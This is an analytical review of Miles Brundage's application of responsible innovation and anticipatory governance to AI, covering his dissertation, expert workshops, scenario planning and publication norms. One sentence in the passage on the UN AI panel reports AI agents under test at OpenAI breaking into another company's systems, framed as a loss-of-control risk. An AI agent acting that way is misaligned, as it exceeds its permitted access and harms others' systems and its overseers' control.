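# Miles Brundage's responsible innovation approach to governing artificial intelligence

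## Responsible innovation and anticipatory governance before AI

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who earned his doctorate at Arizona State University under the political scientist David Guston, later worked on policy at OpenAI, and now directs AVERI, an institute for auditing AI developers. In his academic work he proposed that societies govern AI with the methods of responsible innovation, also called responsible research and innovation (RRI). This school of thought aims to make those who direct research accountable to the people it will affect. It grew out of disputes over genes, crops and nanotechnology, and Brundage took most of his vocabulary from it.

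### From technology assessment to the nanotechnology law

The US Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, and within a couple of years it had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on how new technologies might affect society. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston place the office in a period when American scientists were soul-searching over pesticides, the Vietnam War and the Tuskegee experiments, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Congress closed the office in the 1990s during budget cuts. Brundage (2019) recounts in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the Dutch and Danish governments, which had imitated the office, went on to pioneer ways for citizens to deliberate about technology, while the United States fell behind in a practice it had started.

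In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, to write safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. They limited the discussion to health and safety. Stilgoe and Guston cite critics who argue that this narrow focus left scientists and officials unprepared for later fights over industrial biotechnology. In the 1990s, the Human Genome Project went further by funding research into the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of its own work. ELSI scholars worked in parallel with the geneticists but at some distance from them, which seemed like a flaw by the time Congress considered nanotechnology.

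The European public rejected genetically modified crops, and policymakers who had not foreseen the crisis wanted to avoid another. In 2004, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis argued that public engagement had to move "upstream", to the stage when researchers are still deciding what to make.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, was the next large American programme. Langdon Winner, a scholar of science and technology studies, told Congress that the programme should connect scientific work with reflection on society more closely than the genome project had. The 21st Century Nanotechnology R&D Act followed in 2003. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) highlights four of its provisions. The Act set up a research programme on nanotechnology's societal dimensions, required the large federally funded nanotechnology centres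 to address societal implications, called for societal concerns to be integrated into laboratory research, and required regular public input into decisions.

Guston had proposed in 2002 that universities set up centres for responsible innovation as a counterweight to commercial pressure on research. The Act gave him an opportunity to create one. In 2004 the National Science Foundation invited bids for a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society, at about $13 million, but split the award between two universities. Arizona State received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010. With less than half the money it had planned for, its centre dropped two of its four research themes, including one on equity and political economy. It later restored a version of that theme, but the cut is relevant to critics' later objection that responsible innovation has too little to offer where people's interests conflict.

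### Anticipatory governance

The Arizona State centre called its guiding idea anticipatory governance. Guston defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to act on many kinds of information and manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He repeated the definition in 2014 in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*. The definition's last clause matters most, because people can change a technology more easily early on, when they know little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, factories, patents and habits make it harder to change.

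Governance here covers much more than government. Guston set his idea between two positions that he thought dominated debate. One was simply to go ahead, in the spirit of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair slogan, "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts." The other was to ban research, or at least halt it until someone had shown it to be safe. Between them he listed licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, technical standards, testing regimes, codes of conduct and public protest, and he also counted the laboratory as a place where governing happens.

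The school's case for giving the public a say in such matters goes back to Winner, who argued in the 1970s that technologies work like legislation. They fix what people can and cannot do, often for decades, so they need something like the public participation that makes laws legitimate. Brundage adopts this as a premise of his own work, holding that people should have influence over technologies that widely affect them. The analogy is a good reason to give the public some say, but it leaves open how much, and who counts as affected when the effects reach everyone.

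Guston insists that anticipation is different from prediction. He traces the word to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and connects it with "capacity". Anticipating means setting out several plausible futures and working through what each would demand, in order to be readier for whichever comes, including one that nobody listed. A plan built on a single predicted future may be useless if the prediction is wrong. A town, for example, can rehearse for floods without knowing the year of the next one. But calling futures plausible doesn't show how likely each one is, and a planner with limited money still has to choose among them. Guston's centre faced this problem too. It found the notion of plausibility "under-developed", held an international workshop on it in November 2009, and tentatively suggested afterwards that plausibility might complement probability or even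 replace it.

In *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) divided the work of anticipatory governance into foresight, engagement and integration. They described the aim as an ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape the issues" that new technologies raise. Selin (2014) quotes this passage in *Negotiating Plausibility*.

Foresight is the part that produces the plausible futures. Staff at the centre wrote short fictional scenes about nanotechnology from the scientific literature, had researchers in the field remove technical mistakes, and gave the scenes to classes and other groups to discuss. They also ran scenario workshops, including one with a laboratory building a table-top device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. The laboratory's researchers changed the focus of their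 work afterwards.

Engagement connects researchers with the general public, ideally so that each learns from the other. The centre's largest attempt was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of spring 2008, which was modelled on the Danish consensus conference and brought lay people together at six sites across the United States to deliberate on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston took it as proof that ordinary citizens can reach discerning judgements about a technology that barely exists yet, though he conceded reasonable worries about the quality of the online sessions and how much such an exercise asks of participants. The event mainly showed that such a forum could be run at national scale, leaving open whether one can alter a decision.

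Integration has social scientists and humanities scholars work alongside scientists and engineers. The main example is Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR, in which ten doctoral students carried out twenty laboratory studies across North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Unlike ordinary ethnographers of science, who observe and explain a laboratory, STIR students intervene by getting researchers to reflect on the social side of their work while they are doing it. According to Guston, the scientists typically became more aware of their own assumptions, some changed their laboratory practice, and contact often continued after the study. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because Guston was describing his own centre's work and doesn't report how many laboratories changed or by how much. Erik Fisher, a leading figure in STIR, later sat on Brundage's doctoral committee.

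In a smaller project at the centre, a team joined one laboratory group at five of its normal meetings over a semester and discussed whatever ethical concerns the group raised. They spent most of the time on the treatment of the group's research animals, mainly primates, rather than on concerns about the distant future.

Barben and colleagues held that the three activities only work together, and the centre's experience supports them. A citizens' forum needs futures to deliberate about, a scenario workshop needs scientists and social scientists who already get on, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs some knowledge of what the public values. In Phoenix, two researchers from the centre worked with the city's planning department to combine all three. They wrote scenarios of urban development, took them to neighbourhoods, and brought emerging nanotechnologies into the discussion of the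 city's long-term plan. Combining the activities is expensive, however, and Guston says it takes large, long-term funding.

### Four dimensions, and a European home

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, which builds on anticipatory governance. They define responsible innovation as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in ..." and give it four dimensions.

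Anticipation means exploring several plausible futures to act well now, and a scenario workshop is one way to do it. Inclusion means bringing the views and interests of affected people into decisions about research, for instance through a citizens' forum. Reflexivity means being aware of the assumptions behind one's own technical work. A visitor to the laboratory can prompt it by asking why the team chose one problem over another. Responsiveness means changing what one does in response to what one learns from the other three, as the diagnostics laboratory did when it shifted its focus. The Dutch authorities failed to do this with smart energy meters. They recognised the privacy objections too late and had to abandon the rollout.

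Brundage links two of the older parts, foresight and engagement, to anticipation and inclusion, and both carry over almost directly. He doesn't match integration with anything, but the Arizona State centre had named one of its research programmes "Reflexivity and Integration", so reflexivity is the natural successor to the laboratory studies. Responsiveness has no single predecessor. Guston's definition included it only as the requirement that society be able to act on what it learns. Listing it separately was an improvement, because a research programme can hold workshops and forums and host a visiting social scientist without changing its work in response.

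The two frameworks also have contributors in common. Guston and Fisher co-wrote *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* with Owen, Stilgoe and two others. It presents a closely related version of the newer framework, whose dimensions are anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive. Anticipatory governance had mostly relied on academic scientists who volunteered, whereas the newer framework, as Stilgoe and Guston explain, targets the institutions and culture of the whole innovation system. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council soon adopted a version called AREA, for anticipation, reflection, engagement and action.

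Responsible innovation had its larger institutional success in Brussels, largely through René von Schomberg, a European Commission official. He published an early definition of responsible research and innovation in 2011 and led its introduction into European Union research funding. One person told Brundage and Guston in an interview that he had been troubled in the late 2000s by how research ethics had narrowed to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, which are offences within the scientific community, and had lost sight of the society around it. Under von Schomberg's 2013 definition, "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other", considering whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society. From 2014 the idea was part of all of Horizon 2020, which von Schomberg and Hankins, in *Introduction to the International Handbook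 on Responsible Innovation*, call the largest research programme in the world.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's four dimensions describe how to make decisions about research, and von Schomberg also specifies what those decisions should serve. He takes these ends from the values behind European Union policy, which include social justice, sustainable development and a competitive market economy. A funding agency can then judge proposals against them. His version is harder to apply in places without an agreed list of public values, and even in Europe a project can serve competitiveness at the expense of sustainability.

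Guston made a more cautious case for American readers. In *Responsible innovation*, a primer for policymakers, Valdivia and Guston (2015) place the approach between the precautionary principle, which recommends action against plausible harms even when nobody can estimate their probability, and "permissionless innovation", whose supporters consider advance regulation inefficient and often dangerous. They present responsible innovation as an incremental reform and suggest university centres that would examine research proposals for their effects on law, inequality and the environment. They also promise that it will not slow innovation, because it widens the options open to researchers and businesses. That promise is hard to reconcile with responsiveness. If anticipation reveals a serious enough harm, the responsible course may be to delay or drop the work, which would leave some researchers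 or businesses with fewer options.

### A movement, studied by two of its members

Brundage's first substantial contribution to the field was *Understanding the movement(s) for responsible innovation*, written with Guston. They reviewed the literature and interviewed people involved in the field to examine whether responsible innovation was a "scientific-intellectual movement". The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross use that term for a group that works together to advance a line of research "in the face of resistance" from colleagues.

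Brundage and Guston found that the description partly fitted responsible innovation. Its advocates had grievances and demands, and believed that other researchers were reluctant to take the social context of their work seriously. Like members of other such movements, they wrote letters to editors, held conferences and founded journals. Some interviewees said responsible innovation was new because it was coherent, whereas earlier efforts had been piecemeal. Advocates often warned against letting it become a checklist. The description fitted less well in two respects, because the movement wanted to change far more than what academics think and it was difficult to say where it began and ended. The study included a case on AI and robotics, and Brundage later described efforts to foster responsibility within AI as a smaller movement of the same type.

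The chapter was published in 2019, but its authors finished it in 2014. Its interviews therefore reflect responsible innovation in its most hopeful year, when the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* published its first issue and Horizon 2020 was just starting. They don't cover how the idea fared once it had funding and official standing.

Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible innovation scholarship*, reviewed slightly more than 300 articles from the journal's first ten years and still called responsible innovation "underdetermined" and "contested". They listed more than sixty of the frameworks and related ideas in those articles, from care ethics to slow innovation. Brundage knew that the four dimensions were one choice among many when he made them his standard for judging AI governance. He said he chose them because the 2013 paper had over 500 citations and no rival list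 had won wide agreement. He also wrote that his dissertation could itself count as part of the responsible innovation movement.

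## The 2016 chapter and the dissertation's argument

### A conversation in 2014

In April 2014, Nick Beckstead called Brundage, then a doctoral student, to ask what responsible innovation could offer people who worry about global catastrophes. Beckstead was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival. Beckstead's notes on the call, *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (2014), describe two communities that barely knew each other.

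The institute often looked twenty years or more ahead, studied a few specific technologies, and made recommendations of its own. Scholars of responsible innovation mostly looked at what laboratories were already doing or would do soon, and wanted institutions that could govern whatever technology came next. Many of them saw the long dispute in nanotechnology over Eric Drexler's vision of molecular manufacturing as a warning against speculating about the distant future, and they treated apocalyptic predictions as something for sociologists to explain. Brundage guessed that this attitude came partly from the poor record of past forecasts and partly from ignorance of what the institute claimed.

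Most of the lessons he listed were ones Beckstead's field could learn from his. Science and technology studies could give researchers on catastrophe a better sense of which developments are inevitable and which depend on choices. Technology assessment had decades of experience in evaluating future risks, and scenario planning could test plans against several contrasting futures. But he acknowledged that technology assessment usually dealt with the middling case, while the institute worried about the worst one, and that no existing framework could handle very small, unorganised groups that might threaten everyone. He thought general frameworks might reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but might not be enough over a longer period.

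Brundage later worked at the institute while he finished his dissertation. In the dissertation, he applied the methods of his old field to some of the concerns of his colleagues there, including the use of AI by criminals and terrorists.

### The chapter and its questions

He had already presented responsible innovation to an AI audience in September 2013, at a conference on the philosophy of AI at St Antony's College, Oxford. The conference programme, PT-AI's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013), lists his talk in the same session as a poll of experts on future AI by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, a colleague of Beckstead's, so people from both communities presented together. Müller edited the resulting book, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, and regrets in it that reviewing and revision took more than a year and a half (Müller, 2016). Brundage's chapter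 therefore came out in 2016 but cites nothing later than 2014.

In his 2016 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation*, Brundage complained that scholars studied the social effects of AI in a "one-off fashion". They took up one application or worry at a time, which gave little guidance to researchers working on anything else. He wanted responsibility to be a continuing part of research across the field, and he asked AI researchers three questions. How might different kinds of AI affect society, and what does that imply for research goals now? Where should people apply AI, how urgently, and with what mix of basic and applied work? What does the public want from AI, and what do people need to know about it?

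Brundage (2015) applied these questions to work and leisure in a workshop paper, *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*. On kinds of AI, he compared systems that complement workers with systems that imitate them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wanted governments to favour the complementary kind because they expected it to spread income more fairly, whereas the AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued that some jobs need human-like machines. On applications, Brundage noted that many people saw elder care as an urgent use and the decision to kill in war as one to avoid. On the public, he wanted researchers to explain, for instance, which jobs machines might soon do, and to change their own goals in response to what people valued. He conceded that individual researchers control only some of these choices. This limit is serious because an employer or a funding agency often sets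 a project's goal and application before the researcher joins.

The third question was vaguer in the chapter than in the talk. In 2013 Brundage asked researchers to engage "communities that may be affected by one's research", but in the chapter he asked them to engage "the public". The wider term suits a technology with uses everywhere, but an affected community is easier for a researcher to find.

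In the dissertation Brundage added a fourth question, which asked how people can prevent harmful uses of AI and how developers can cooperate to publish and deploy it responsibly. He explained that the original three left out publication and did little to convey AI's generality. His view of openness had also shifted. In the 2015 paper he discussed open-source code as a matter of equality, contrasting it with patents that corporations guard. By 2019 he was also considering who might misuse code that anyone could download.

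### The argument from generality

The fourth question comes from the dissertation's central argument. AI is a general purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the economy. An AI system costs very little to copy, but only a few organisations have the talent and computing power to build the most advanced ones. Nobody can foresee all the uses of such a technology. Responsible developers must therefore pay special attention to what they publish and cooperate with one another.

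Brundage took his definition of a general purpose technology from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, who found only two dozen examples in history. Such a technology must have a fairly distinct core shared by its applications, plenty of room for improvement, a variety of uses, and spillover effects. AI easily meets most of these requirements. Brundage called the common core the most questionable one, because AI researchers use methods as different as tree search, which works through possible sequences of moves, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

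He answered that AI as a whole plausibly qualifies, and that other scholars had made a case for deep learning alone. He also cited Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who were confident that AI belongs in the category but used a different definition, which requires a technology to be pervasive, improvable and able to prompt further inventions. That definition doesn't require a core, so their conclusion doesn't resolve the doubt about whether AI has one. Deep learning is the better candidate because it uses one general procedure, adjusting the numerical weights in a network until inputs produce the right outputs, and engineers apply it to images, speech and text. The spread of large language models since 2019 has strengthened the case.

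The rest of the argument holds even if AI has no single core. Brundage distinguished between a technique with uses in many industries and a single system that can do many tasks with little extra training. He said he relied mainly on the wide range of uses, but his conclusion about publication also depends on versatile systems. Electricity, for example, has uses in every industry, but nobody debates whether to publish it. A developer faces a hard decision about release when one file can serve many purposes, as with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could produce poetry, prose and computer code.

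An analysis from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, treats AI as one of a set of tools that governments should consider together. It suggests that digital platforms may be the most fundamental of these tools because they collect the data on which AI depends. If so, rules about publishing models will miss much of what makes the models' owners powerful.

Because computing resources were concentrated in 2019, a few organisations could decide which AI systems to release, but they could not take them back afterwards. Google Brain and DeepMind routinely ran experiments on hundreds or thousands of computing cores, when other groups had fewer than a hundred. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 that November, a public website was running it within an hour. This is a good reason to focus governance on the moment of release, for as long as resources stay concentrated. Brundage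 and Bryson (2016) had already noted in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* that barriers to entry were falling as tools became easier to use. In a footnote to the dissertation, Brundage accepted that holding a system back makes most sense when it is expensive to reproduce, and less when the advance is a new algorithm that others can copy cheaply.

Brundage used one of his own workshops to show the limits of foresight. Experts there had warned about fake media in general but didn't foresee pornographic videos with other people's faces inserted, which appeared while he and his co-authors were still writing up the results. Brundage also pointed out that generality makes some uses easier to foresee, because a government or company can decide to develop AI for farming or mental health. Progress in a basic ability can also point to many uses at once, as better machine vision does for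 surveillance, medical scans and photo tagging. People can therefore foresee many kinds of use but not every instance. That limit is enough to support his argument, since a developer who can't list the uses can't write a rule for each of them.

Brundage made publication norms central because release is the one decision that comes before all the uses of a system. These norms are the shared expectations about what developers release, when and to whom. AI researchers had a strong habit of openness. Brundage accepted that biologists and computer security experts had debated the same issue before, and he did not think that publication mattered more than how companies deploy their products. But his argument is incomplete, because if nobody can foresee all the harmful uses of a system, nobody can foresee all the good ones either, and a developer who withholds it prevents both. The argument gives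 developers a reason to deliberate before they publish, but it doesn't settle what they should decide.

The case for cooperation is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar system a month later, and each has a reason to publish because publication brings recognition. Governments have a similar problem when they can't tell whether another country's AI research is military. Brundage found that scholars of responsible innovation had recognised the need for collective action but had done little to analyse the incentives behind it. However, the cooperation he proposes fits awkwardly with inclusion, because when a handful of developers agree among themselves on what to release, the decision stays with the people whom responsible innovation is meant to hold to account.

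Brundage also had a personal stake in this part of the dissertation. His committee approved the dissertation in April 2018, but the final version is dated December 2019 and draws heavily on GPT-2, which OpenAI announced between those dates. He disclosed that he had been directly involved in GPT-2's publication.

### Verdicts on AI governance

Brundage then judged AI governance by the four dimensions of responsible innovation and found it weak on all of them. His evidence is strongest on inclusion, where he had seen both a good example and a poor one.

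NASA wanted the public's views on protecting the Earth from asteroids and on exploiting them. With Arizona State University and other partners, it held two meetings and an online discussion with a representative sample of lay people. The participants received carefully prepared background material, explored scenarios with facilitators, and put questions to experts. The organisers passed on the experts' answers anonymously and in writing, so that a speaker's reputation or manner wouldn't sway anyone. NASA also had a real choice between several options. In 2016 the White House ran a series of workshops on AI, partly to engage the public, and Brundage attended two. They were mostly lectures followed by questions, covered a narrow range of opinion about the future, and left each speaker to decide what a non-expert needed to know.

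Brundage had been a facilitator at the asteroid meeting in Phoenix, so he was hardly neutral, but his description makes the contrast in design clear enough. He doesn't report whether the citizens changed what NASA did. The 2008 national forum on nanotechnology had left the same question open. He also observed that people in AI tended to use "inclusion" to mean hiring more women and members of racial minorities. He supported that, but a more diverse staff does not by itself give affected communities a say in design.

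On responsiveness, his main complaint was that AI principles were too abstract to affect anyone's daily work. He quoted one of the Asilomar Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published after a 2017 conference. It states that the goal of research should be "to create not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", which would probably not stop any researcher. More specific principles existed, but people ignored them. In 2011 a group convened by a British research council wrote that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and that their machine nature should be transparent. Hanson Robotics nonetheless presented its robot Sophia as a being with interests of its own, and Saudi Arabia gave it honorary citizenship.

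McAfee had said it was too early for explicit AI policy, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said it was too early for regulation. Brundage and Bryson replied that AI already affected billions of people and that governments were already shaping it through research grants, patent law and rules for driverless cars. In the dissertation, Brundage borrowed Guston's phrase "politics of novelty" for a related habit, in which advocates call a technology new when they want funding and ordinary when someone proposes to govern it.

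It is harder to say how far AI researchers had changed their behaviour. Several told Brundage in interviews that they struggled to recruit colleagues to work on safety. He acknowledged that more people were working on social issues than before, but noted that work on capabilities had grown too. He said it was unclear whether the average researcher had changed. His introduction described responsiveness as "minimal", but "unclear" fits this evidence better.

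Brundage's case on reflexivity depends mostly on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers wrongly believed that others shared their views on how soon certain advances would come. The survey is suggestive, but it measures how well researchers know their colleagues' opinions. A researcher could know those perfectly without having examined their own assumptions.

On anticipation, Brundage found many predictions but no common method. Some forecasters extrapolated from computer hardware, others polled experts, and most concentrated on technical trends or extreme outcomes. He cited a 2005 collection of essays on the next 25 years of AI that mentioned neural networks only in passing, about seven years before deep learning began to transform the field. This failure looks worse in hindsight than it was, because neural networks were one minor method among many in 2005. But Brundage's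 standard required the essayists only to treat the rise of neural networks as one plausible future among several, which is fair to ask of a book looking 25 years ahead.

### The comparison with energy

Brundage used energy as an example of more disciplined anticipation. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) gathers detailed data on prices and volumes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects and combines expert judgements and reports the remaining uncertainty. The literature on climate scenarios is large, so a new analysis can start from earlier ones and people can identify where they disagree. Forecasters of AI usually started from scratch. Brundage wrote that there was "nothing remotely resembling an IPCC or EIA for AI".

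Brundage knew the example was awkward, because decades of excellent climate analysis had not solved climate change. He therefore claimed only that disciplined anticipation might be necessary for good governance, but not sufficient. Energy analysts also have an advantage that institutions alone can't supply, because they can count barrels, kilowatt-hours and tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI researchers, as Brundage noted elsewhere in the dissertation, had no agreed way to measure progress.

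Part of the gap has since closed. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and which first appeared in full in January 2025, gives governments a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covered seven areas, from the economy to human rights. It warned that policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, which is close to the dilemma that gave rise to anticipatory governance. The report also estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

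Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel works independently of governments and reports every year. It can also publish shorter briefs, which get less scientific scrutiny. In September 2026 it used one to examine how AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). An IPCC-style cycle would be too slow for events like that. But Oweke warns that governments may disregard findings they had no part in, and notes that four of the panel's forty experts work mainly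 for large American technology companies.

The panel has also drawn criticism that Brundage might have shared. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Brundage had used "AI system" as shorthand for "AI socio-technical system" to keep attention on those people.

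His remark about the IPCC is therefore out of date. The panel has not made his point about the Energy Information Administration out of date, because the panel synthesises existing research and does not collect its own statistics.

### Two recommendations

At the end of the dissertation, Brundage recommended that governments, companies and trade groups search systematically for beneficial uses of AI. He regretted that there was no "GiveWell for AI", a reference to the organisation that compares charities by how much good they do. Such a body would rank possible applications by their effects on society and their cost-effectiveness, and funders would pay for the best ones, perhaps especially those that no company would find profitable. He argued that AI suits this kind of effort because developers can often build new applications on existing technology and deliver them through phones that people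 already own. But a ranking needs an agreed measure of benefit, and people who disagree about what AI is for will also disagree about how to measure its benefits.

Brundage also recommended that far more people take part in decisions about AI, since a general purpose technology affects nearly everyone and only a tiny fraction of them had been seriously involved. He warned that if only a small group used his methods, the result could be groupthink and elitism, and that group could reap the benefits, as happened when oil companies first adopted scenario planning.

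In *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, Buhmann and Fieseler support public deliberation on AI but identify two obstacles: the opacity of the systems and the gap in knowledge between experts and citizens. NASA's organisers had dealt with a similar gap by preparing their participants well. Opacity is harder to overcome, because even experts may be unable to explain why a system behaves as it does.

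Brundage did little to carry out this recommendation himself. He left public engagement outside the scope of the dissertation and designed his trials mainly for experts. His reasons were that only a few thousand researchers and a few hundred policy analysts were focused on AI, and that the public knew little about it.

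## Three methods tried on AI, 2017 to 2019

Brundage tried three methods on those experts, who in his view argued about the future of AI without examining their own assumptions. One was expert elicitation, in which a researcher systematically collects experts' judgements in a form that allows comparison. Another was scenario planning, which Brundage had already suggested to Beckstead in 2014. The third was formal modelling, which expresses assumptions in mathematics or computer code to find out what follows from them.

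### Experts on malicious use

In February 2017, Brundage and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gathered about three dozen people in Oxford for two days to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. The participants' fields included cybersecurity, machine learning, counterterrorism and autonomous weapons. On the first day they heard talks and split into groups to identify the risks that deserved attention. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable.

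The vote was the most formal part of the exercise, but Brundage acknowledged that it fell well short of strict expert elicitation, in which experts give probabilities, consider the evidence and other views, and then revise their estimates. He found near-unanimity on some countermeasures and deep disagreement on others, but the dissertation contains no vote counts.

The workshop report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), appeared a year later, after further research. Looking about five years ahead, Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and to allow some new ones. One of their main examples was spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than sending everyone the same message, but it takes skilled labour. Software that did the research and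 writing would let a criminal send tailored messages to huge numbers of people, even in a language the criminal doesn't speak.

They were more tentative about publication. They suggested studying whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, share it only with trusted organisations, or let customers use a system through a central service without getting a copy. Companies now offer most of their strongest models through such services. The ideas about openness were controversial among experts who read the drafts. Brundage concluded that AI researchers would tolerate speculation about misuse but were sceptical of anything that might change their publishing habits. He accepted that they might be right to be sceptical.

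The report was partly right about fake video. Its authors described realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks they had never made, and recognized that people could dismiss genuine recordings as forgeries. But the workshop participants had not anticipated the face-swapped pornography that spread on Reddit from late 2017, first of celebrities and then of private individuals, sometimes as "revenge porn". The authors added a passage on these "deepfakes" before publication, but treated them mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video and as evidence that websites can slow the spread of a technique.

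The experts could have done better, because the blogger Samim Weninger had described something broadly similar in 2015. Brundage later asked which kinds of expertise researchers had failed to draw on. One answer may be expertise in online abuse, since the participants included AI developers, security researchers and lawyers but nobody from an organisation that deals mainly with that problem. OpenAI did draw on such experts when it used research on misuse to decide how to release GPT-2.

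The participants agreed surprisingly often about which misuses were plausible within five years. Brundage couldn't tell whether this reflected real knowledge or overconfidence after a run of successes in AI. Without probabilities, it is also hard to score their judgement in hindsight. In his conclusion he proposed collecting forecasts and later showing the experts the results, which would help them improve and show who was good at forecasting.

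The Forecasting Research Institute now does something similar on a much larger scale. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, regularly asks more than 300 experts for forecasts over three years and compares these with forecasts from the public and from people with strong forecasting records. This makes it possible to check the experts' accuracy, but someone still has to think of the right questions. Nobody at the 2017 workshop raised the subject of pornographic deepfakes, so nobody there would have estimated their probability.

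### Four futures for AI

Modern scenario planning goes back to Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Its advocates say it kept Shell from paralysis in the oil crisis of the 1970s, because the company had already considered such a shock. In June 2017, Brundage and Lauren Keeler, a member of his doctoral committee, ran a scenario workshop in Oxford with eleven participants. Most were white, male and already involved in discussions of AI.

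The group looked for two features of the future that were uncertain, important and open to influence. They chose whether countries and companies would compete or cooperate over AI, and how far governments would treat AI as a matter of security, for example by classifying research or restricting exports. Combining the two gave a grid of four futures, and smaller groups worked on one each.

| | Cooperation | Competition |
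|---|---|---|
| High government security control | "Collective Security" or "AI Arms Control": governments and large technology companies unite against threats such as ransomware and attacks by small groups | Unnamed: cyber-conflict and drone warfare between states, nationalised AI, export controls and strong surveillance |
| Low government security control | "Moderate AI Progress for the Public Good" or "Nice Happy-Clappy World": companies compete over products but share research, and taxes spread the wealth | "The Market for AI": investors remain important, and companies automate whatever they can collect data about |

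The grid separated government control of AI from competition over it, which people often conflate. Governments can take firm control of AI in order to cooperate, as they do in arms control, and companies can compete fiercely while governments show little interest in its military uses. Brundage's main lesson was that decisions made now can change who has power later. For example, if governments start to treat AI as a security matter, academics may lose influence to them. That would be awkward for responsible innovation, which had worked largely through universities and research funders.

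Brundage also tested whether the workshop had found anything that existing policy work had missed. He searched two influential analyses, a 2016 White House report and a 2017 paper by the law professor Ryan Calo, for terms connected with malicious use and international cooperation. Neither mentioned terrorists, and he found little on ideas such as a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva. This is a weak test of the June workshop, because he had already spent much of that year studying malicious use. A word search for missing topics also can't show that a policy would fail in one of the four futures.

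Nine participants completed surveys before and after the workshop. Brundage had predicted that they would become less confident in their expectations. Their mean confidence was 58.75 before and 58.59 after, on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 100 (certainty). He had calculated in advance that such a small group was unlikely to produce a statistically significant result. He had also planned to compare the participants with people who used a formal model, but that part of the project didn't use the same survey questions, so he had no comparison group. He printed all six of his original hypotheses, including those he couldn't test.

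An average can stay the same when people move in opposite directions, and some participants reported learning something. One "had a better appreciation for China", and another began to consider more scenarios. A third learned relevant things but wasn't sure they had affected any preferences. Brundage, who had designed and run the workshop, counted such comments as partial success in increasing reflexivity. The comments show that some people found the day useful, but not that it improved their judgement or changed their later work.

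The survey was more revealing about openness. Nine people said how open AI research should be around the time that machines can do most tasks better and more cheaply than human workers. Two wanted it completely open, one mostly open, two an even mixture and four mostly closed. Eight described the field at the time of the survey as mostly open, and one as completely open. Brundage suggested that AI experts might agree about current norms but disagree about what should replace them. Nine people are far too few to establish that, and someone who wanted secrecy around very powerful AI could still have favoured openness in 2017. But if experts already disagree this much about the goal, better forecasts alone won't produce shared publication norms.

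The workshop spent so long choosing the two dimensions that nobody had time to turn the notes into full stories. More recent scenario work has put far more effort into the story. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed account of the next few years with two alternative endings. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Readers can dispute its events one by one, which they can't do with the sketches from Oxford. But it follows one main line of events for most of its length, and Brundage had warned that people who read only a narrow range of scenarios may become overconfident.

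### A simulation of openness

Experts disagreed about openness, and a model might have helped them work out its effects. Brundage and the software engineer David Kristoffersson tried to build one with agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates many actors who follow set rules. Each simulated AI developer had some capabilities it could share, such as algorithms and code, and others it couldn't easily share, such as skilled staff and money for hardware. The developers shared their research with all, some or none of the others, and then did more research. At the end the program measured how unequal they had become.

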